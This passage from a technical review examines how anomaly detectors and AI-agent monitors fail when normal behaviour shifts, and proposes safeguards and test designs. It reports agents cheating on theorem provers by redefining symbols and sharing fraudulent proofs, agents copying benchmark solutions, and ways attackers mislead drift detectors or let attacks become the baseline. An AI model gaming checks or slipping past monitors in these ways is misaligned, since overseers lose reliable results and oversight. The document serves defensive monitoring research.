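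The same kind of spread has appeared in less controlled settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes theorem-proving agents that shared a library of accepted proofs. Fraudulent proofs entered the library automatically, and other agents found them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that undesired behaviour also seems to have spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. It calls the strength of the effect "not yet clear", since agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

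### Planned changes and frequent changes

A company that runs AI agents often knows about a change before it happens, whereas banks had no such warning of the lockdowns. The company decides when to install a new model, connect a new tool or give its agents a new kind of work, so it can test its monitor beforehand.

Operators outside AI can have this advantage too. The grid company could have known when it would update its own computers, and a plant manager knows when a start-up is due. But the advantage doesn't cover every change in an AI system. Customers can start pasting in whole codebases without telling anyone, and Sangfor had to deal with 15 new kinds of threat in about two months. Operators can also be wrong about their own systems, as Anthropic's staff were when they believed that the hacking exercises had no internet connection.

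An agent's work can change much more often than a plant's, which puts its monitor at a disadvantage. The sodium test loop hardly ever left steady operation, whereas an office agent may book a flight, correct a spreadsheet and answer a complaint in one morning. If a monitor like AcMAS needs 200 harmless records to recover from each new task, it will be unreliable for a fifth of the time when new tasks arrive every 1,000 records, and all of the time when they arrive every 200.

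Putting all the tasks into one baseline stops the false alarms but makes the monitor less sensitive. If the network in the failed-login example kept alternating between its two regimes, the sliding window's threshold would stay near 225. On a typical quiet day, with 100 failed logins, an attacker could then make more than 120 further failed attempts without setting off the alarm. The motor's start-up had a similar effect on the thresholds for steady running.

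Shop customers also switch between patterns, as the Belgian payments did between working days and weekends. But those patterns recur on a known calendar, so a bank can collect many examples of each. An agent's next task, however, may be one it has never done before.

### Rarity and purpose

An LLM monitor can assess the purpose of an action, while a classical anomaly detector measures only how unusual it is. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) report a small experiment comparing the two approaches on an older problem, suspicious logins. They staged 75 scenarios on a test network, gave descriptions of them to language models, and compared the results with those of OpenSearch, a statistical detector that looks for departures from past activity.

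The best language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified 89% of the scenarios correctly, compared with 49% for OpenSearch. The published rates imply that 51 scenarios were suspicious and 24 were normal. Llama missed 6 of the suspicious ones and raised 2 false alarms, while OpenSearch missed 38 and raised none. Llama was far better at recognising attacks that didn't stand out statistically, but its false alarm rate was about 8%. If 2% of scenarios were attacks, only about 18% of its alarms would be true, though this estimate is rough because it rests on two false alarms. The language models also had help that OpenSearch didn't, because their prompt listed seven behavioural cues.

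A monitor also has difficulty judging an action's purpose when it lacks a crucial fact. Zhong and colleagues give an example from a benchmark in which agents had to repair software. Some agents used a routine command that lists a project's past changes. On this benchmark the history accidentally contained the solutions, so the agents could copy them. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after reading a report that described the loophole.

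Hodoscope found the same behaviour by comparing models, without a description of the loophole. One model used the command much more than the others did, although it made up only 2% of that model's actions. A person following Hodoscope's ranking would have reached a confirmed case after reviewing about three actions, compared with 29 in random order. A monitor that judges purpose therefore doesn't make detectors of rare behaviour obsolete, because the two catch different things.

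Agents can also change what something means without changing how it looks. In the DeepMind case, according to The Next Web, an agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem. The text of the theorem stayed the same, but the statement became trivially true, and the automatic checker accepted the proof. A monitor would have had to check the definitions to catch this, because neither the rarity of the text nor its apparent purpose would have revealed the change.

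### The case for and against carrying the older lessons over

One reason to expect AI monitors to fail in the same way is that several of the failures don't depend on what the detector monitors. When attacks are rare, most of an AI monitor's alarms are false too. Its thresholds also go out of date, and even a large language model can't separate an attack from a harmless change that produces the same data. The test results are also similar. Probes ranked examples from new datasets poorly, as LightGBM did with pandemic payments, and in both fields some detectors had a good AUROC but useless thresholds. Sangfor's guardrail shows that at least some of these failures happen outside the laboratory.

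AI monitors may not fail in the same way, because the older detectors mostly learned what was normal, while most AI monitors learn what is harmful or follow written instructions. Slow poisoning, one of the best-studied failures of the older detectors, has no direct equivalent in a frozen probe. The operator of an AI system can rerun stored prompts through a new model, and an LLM monitor can compare an action with what the user asked for. Some of the changes tested in the laboratory were also extreme, such as replacing every tool at once. *Skynet* (2026) reports a detector for agent workflows that caught most anomalies in four settings with a single threshold and a false alarm rate below 1%.

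The *Skynet* result is weaker than it looks because, as Abbasi and colleagues note, the harmless and anomalous examples came from different sources. A detector can therefore do well by recognising the source. The objection about learning is more serious, because it means that the evidence on absorption, from Abilene and the water plant, applies to AI only where a monitor updates itself from live data. For those monitors, the evidence is a good reason to run the missing test, in which an attack begins on the same day as a new task and the monitor has to select which data to learn from. The lessons about rare attacks, outdated thresholds and unfamiliar inputs apply to frozen monitors too, and engineers can rely on them now.

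## What keeps a detector useful while normal behaviour is changing

After normal behaviour changes abruptly, a detector can pass unfamiliar cases to a person, treat them as normal, or keep raising alarms. Engineers have built methods around each option, and operators can add safeguards that need no new algorithm. Most of these reduce false alarms, but they take staff time, slow the detector's learning or cause it to miss attacks.

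### Setting unfamiliar cases aside

Conformal rejection lets a classifier decline to judge a case that is unlike its training data. Transcend, a method for malware classifiers, works this way, and so does its successor Transcendent, which Han and colleagues tried on the supercomputer logs. Both need a measure of strangeness α, such as the distance from a case to the nearest training examples. Engineers calculate α for *n* calibration examples of a known class. When the classifier assigns a new case to that class, the system calculates

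p = (number of calibration examples with αᵢ ≥ α) / *n*

Suppose a detector labels a payment harmless, but only 2 of 200 harmless calibration payments are at least as strange, which gives a p-value of 0.01. If the cut-off is 0.05, the system sets the payment aside for a person to review. As long as new harmless payments resemble the calibration ones, the system sets aside about 5% of them.

A regime shift breaks that condition. In the failed-login example, practically no harmless day before the new program reached 160 failed logins, so a typical day afterwards has a p-value of 0. The system sets aside nearly every day, with or without an attack, and the queue of cases to label is as long as the list of alarms it replaces. Setting cases aside does keep the detector from training on unfamiliar ones until somebody has labelled them. Even so, in Han and colleagues' test, the modified Transcendent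 missed more anomalies than the unchanged detector.

The choice of α also matters. The averaging probe for Gemini gave long prompts containing an attack almost the same score as harmless ones. If α were based on that score, the attack would get a high p-value and the detector would miss it.

### Treating common behaviour as normal

Other methods decide whether new behaviour is normal without asking a person, by assuming that attacks are rarer or briefer than the new normal behaviour. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) describes AnDri, which stores several normal patterns, such as a heartbeat at rest and one while running. A pattern is active if enough recent data resemble it. When no stored pattern is active, AnDri groups the recent data by shape and takes the largest group as a candidate. It accepts the candidate as normal if the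 pattern is new and common enough. It also keeps inactive patterns, so it can recognise behaviour that returns each December.

A harmless event too brief to form a large group still counts as an anomaly, and an attack that repeats often enough can come to count as normal. The intruder who adds 40 failed logins every day is a harder problem because every day of the new regime includes the attack, so there is no separate attack pattern to reject.

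In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues describe a system that relies on attacks being brief. It cuts recent web traffic into slices of a little over two hours and trains a small model on each. It then checks every packet against all of these models, discards those that too many models flag as abnormal, and trains the main detector on the rest. The system keeps 25 slices, and each new one replaces the oldest. A detector trained on uncleaned traffic caught none of the test attacks on either of two university servers. With fully automatic cleaning, it caught 93% on one server and all of them on the other.

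On the first server, the system initially kept a packet if no more than 35% of the votes were against it. If all votes count equally, 17 of the 25 models must accept an attack before it enters the training data, so the attack has to last about two days. New legitimate behaviour has to last just as long to be included. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues concede that their system can't distinguish a legitimate change from a long attack, and they suggest using outside evidence, such as alerts from other sites or error messages from the protected server.

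*Telosian*, by Olarra Maldonado, Meeuwissen and colleagues, describes a detector built on the isolation forest that varies how fast it learns. The detector measures how much the latest batch of data differs from earlier data, on a scale from 0 to 1, and replaces more of its trees when the difference is large. With 256 trees, it replaces 64 at a difference of 0.3 and 128 at a difference of 0.7. Fast learning ends a flood of false alarms sooner, but it also shortens the time an attack must last before the detector treats it as normal.

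### Relying on history

In *METER*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) assume that past data contain the main patterns and that new data usually depart from them only slightly. Their system trains an autoencoder on past data. A second network estimates the uncertainty about each new case. When uncertainty is high, a third network adjusts the autoencoder's parameters for that case, so the detector adapts without retraining.

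A lockdown can make nearly all the data very different from past data, which violates the assumption. An unfamiliar attack can also cause the same uncertainty as an unfamiliar purchase. If the adjusted autoencoder then reconstructs the attack well, the attack's anomaly score will be low.

A later version, DyMETER, also adjusts the alarm threshold, using the scores of recent cases it has classified as normal. An attack it misclassifies as normal therefore helps set the next threshold. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Every Ripple*, tested DyMETER on readings from an insect sensor during abrupt temperature changes. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary isolation forest.

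Zhu and colleagues also split these readings into five periods and compared two versions of DyMETER. One received further training in each new period, and the other only made its automatic adjustments. Their average AUROCs were 0.796 and 0.795, so the extra training made almost no difference. They suggest this may be because an autoencoder with too much freedom also learns to reconstruct anomalies.

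### Tracing where unusual behaviour came from

*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an intrusion detector that uses the origin of unusual behaviour as evidence. The detector records what each program on a computer reads, writes or starts. It assumes attacks arrive over the network, so every network connection starts with a suspicion score of 1 and every file and program with a score of 0. When information passes between two of these, the recipient's score becomes 0.95 times the higher of their two scores.

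If a program behaves unusually but its suspicion score is below 0.5, METANOIA adds it to a memory of harmless changes. If the score is higher, METANOIA investigates the program further and does not add it. An employee who starts using old software in a new way should therefore soon stop triggering alarms.

This is better evidence than frequency, because an attacker can't lower the suspicion just by repeating an action. But legitimate updates also arrive over the network, and an attack from a USB stick would start with a suspicion of 0. The signal also weakens with each transfer, so after 14 transfers something that came from the network no longer counts as suspicious (0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49).

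### False alarms and misses together

Three of these studies counted both kinds of error.

| Test | Detectors compared | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Fixed → updated (Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues) | 0.61% → 0.62% | 5.3% → 1.6% |
| Mailing-list server | Fixed → updated | 0.13% → 0.26% | 0% → 0% |
| Company servers, group 1 | Constant updates → Telosian (Olarra Maldonado and colleagues) | 15,616 → 9,403 | 5,084 → 6,171 |
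| Company servers, group 2 | Constant updates → Telosian | 12,993 → 9,670 | 3,610 → 3,846 |
| Company servers, group 3 | Constant updates → Telosian | 7,282 → 7,159 | 5,262 → 5,259 |
| Computers under staged attacks, average of six recordings | KAIROS → METANOIA (Ying and colleagues) | 7.3 → 6.7 time windows | 1.3 → 0.2 time windows |

The first two rows come from a period when the traffic hardly changed. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues also tested both detectors on traffic from months later. Both raised more alarms at first, but the updated detector's alarm rate then fell below 1% while the fixed one's stayed at about 7%. The paper gives no miss rate for that test, so we can't tell whether the updated detector was still catching attacks.

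The F-scores reported by Olarra Maldonado and colleagues imply that the first group had about 8,500 anomalous records, so Telosian's miss rate rose from 60% to 73%, though they describe the increase in misses as slight. Many of the extra misses came late in bursts of similar anomalies, after the first anomalies had set off alarms. The researchers argue that these misses needn't matter, because staff would already be investigating. That is reasonable if a burst is a single incident, but a second intruder could go unnoticed during it. The researchers also created the sudden changes by joining records from different machines.

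METANOIA improved on both counts and raised about one false alarm a day. Continuous learning alone was not enough to achieve this, since a version without METANOIA's other components caught every attack but raised an average of 340 false alarms per recording, in roughly half of all 15-minute windows. Even the full system raises false alarms just after a change, until the new behaviour settles.

METANOIA's protection also depends on complete logs. One recording lacked the events that show programs starting other programs, so suspicion couldn't spread properly. Twelve attack-related entries got into the memory of harmless behaviour, and METANOIA missed one of the three windows that contained an attack.

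AnDri and DyMETER are harder to judge because their published results use AUROC and similar measures that don't depend on a threshold. Park and colleagues found that AnDri's AUROC fell as anomalies became more common or more like normal data.

### When an attacker misleads the drift detector

Some systems adapt only after a separate drift detector reports a change. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, consider an attacker who injects data so that a drift detector treats new samples as familiar. A false report of drift might also help an attacker. DyMETER discards its old scores when it detects drift, so an attacker who triggered a false detection could influence the data used to set the next threshold.

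Kuppa and Le-Khac built a drift detector that measures how far a sample is from the average of each known class. On network traffic without injected data, it caught 92% of samples from two classes left out of training, and 79% when four classes were left out. When an attacker had manipulated 20% of the test data, its accuracy stayed stable, while the rival detectors' accuracy fell steeply.

The test shows that attackers can mislead drift detectors that work well under ordinary drift. It is weaker evidence for the new detector, because the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed drift from false reports of drift.

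### Safeguards during a planned change

Operators who know that a change is coming can prepare for it, whichever detector they use.

**One safeguard is to update the baseline only for approved changes.** The approval should state the expected size of the change as well as its date. Suppose staff run the new login program on an isolated network, find that it adds 60 failed logins a day, and set the new mean at 160. If the live count then averages 200, the other 40 remain unexplained, and the detector doesn't add them to the baseline. None of the experiments above tied updates to a change log, but Shire and Kim did something similar with probes when they used stored harmless prompts to reset thresholds after a model update. The safeguard requires a trial before every change, and it fails if the approved software is malicious.

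**Running the old and new baselines side by side** may catch anomalies that one alone would miss. In Ndichu and Ozawa's study of network alerts, the original and adapted classifiers each caught important alerts that the other missed. Ndichu and Ozawa did not test the combination, but based on their published results, it would have caught about 55% of the important alerts, compared with 40% for the adapted classifier alone. It would also have raised at least as many false alarms as the adapted classifier. Running the old detector does not help if it flags everything after the change.

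**Injecting known test attacks** lets staff measure misses during the change, when real labels are scarce. Researchers routinely inject attacks, as in the replayed attacks on cloud software and the simulated floods on Abilene, though not to guide operators through a live change. The sample needs to be large, because a detector that catches all of 30 varied test attacks could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. Staff also learn little from these tests about new kinds of attack, and they must keep the test attacks out of the training data, or the detector may learn to accept them.

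**Operators can add human review for a fixed period**, but staff time limits how much they can check. Olarra Maldonado and colleagues cite a company that could label only 80 malware samples a day, whereas the grid's Computer C raised about 440 false alarms a day after its update. An operator who labelled 200 log entries in half an hour could keep up, but probably without examining each one closely.

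Reviewers also need to check some cases that set off no alarm, or they won't find what the detector missed. If one such case in 1,000 is an attack, checking 80 a day for a month would find only two or three attacks. The review period should last longer than the usual delay in getting labels. DAICS and OWAD both depend on human review, but their tests don't show how long that review should last.

**A limit that never adapts can catch attacks that an adaptive one misses.** In the failed-login example, suppose staff keep the 30-day window but add a permanent limit of 200 failed logins a day. Once the new program is running, a harmless day has almost no chance of exceeding that limit. With both in place, the detector catches an attack that adds 60 failed logins 98% of the time, compared with about 16% on the twentieth day with the window alone. An intruder who adds 40 a day sets off the alarm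 on about half the days for as long as the attack lasts, even after the window has come to treat the extra logins as normal.

Staff can choose 200 only if they expect a new mean near 160. If the next program raises the mean to 210, the limit will cause many false alarms again. Limits based on what a system can safely tolerate are less likely to go out of date. For example, a tank overflows at the same level however its pumps run. None of the experiments above measured how much such a limit helps an adaptive detector during a regime shift.

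### When an AI model, its tools or its tasks change

Operators of AI systems can often apply these safeguards before customers use a new model or tool.

| Planned change | What operators can do beforehand | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Rerun stored harmless and harmful prompts, then reset or retrain the probe | In nine tests by Shire and Kim, a reset threshold brought the false alarm rate back close to its target |
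| New tools | Run harmless tasks and planted attacks with the new tools, and hide some tool names during training | In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, hidden names kept false alarms steady, but the ranking still got worse |
| New kind of task | Collect supervised harmless sessions before letting the monitor adapt | AcMAS, the monitor that Xu and colleagues tested, needed 200 to 300 harmless records |

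A new model version is the easiest of these changes to handle, because the old prompts are still available. For new tools, operators have to create sessions, and the test attacks they write may differ from real ones. A new kind of task is the hardest, since nobody knows yet how customers will phrase their requests.

Conformal rejection could help with the third case. An engineer could measure how far a prompt's activations are from those of stored prompts and send the most distant prompts to an LLM monitor or a person. The distance should use more than the probe's own score, which can be ordinary even for an unusual prompt. If the new task is very different, though, the system would at first forward nearly every prompt.

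An agent monitor could store several normal patterns, as AnDri does, with a separate baseline for each kind of task, such as booking flights or correcting spreadsheets. This would avoid relying on one broad baseline that accepts too much. But the system would have to choose the baseline from the user's request, because otherwise an attacker who controls a webpage could influence the choice.

Tracking origins, as METANOIA does, would also suit agents. A monitor could mark text from emails and webpages as untrusted and follow it into later tool calls, much as AgentTracer looks for a path from an outside source to a suspicious action. Unlike in METANOIA, the suspicion should probably not fade at every step, since an agent may act on a planted instruction dozens of steps after reading it.

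Fixed limits are simpler. In the loan example, a bank could require the customer to confirm any new beneficiary. The customer could then stop the agent from adding the false "security audit" address, even if the monitor had never encountered the bank's tools.

### What a useful test would measure

A test of any of these methods should separate the effect of the change from the effect of the attack. This requires four conditions: no change and no attack, a change alone, an attack alone, and both starting on the same day. Researchers could add attacks that start a week before or after the change. They should use the same attacks with and without the change, so that any difference in the number of missed attacks comes from the change.

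In a test, the monitor should have only the labels that operators would have had at the time. A threshold chosen afterwards with complete labels, as in the Telosian test, makes a detector look better than it would be in use.

The researchers should report each day's false alarms and misses at the threshold in use, and the staff time needed. They should also record how long recovery takes and whether an attack that began on the first day still sets off alarms a month later. A monitor that stops raising alarms after three days may have adapted to the harmless change, learned to treat the attack as normal, or both.

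The test also needs about 200 separate attacks in each condition to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% with reasonable reliability. Two hundred records from one long attack would not be enough, because a detector that misses one of them will probably miss most of the others.
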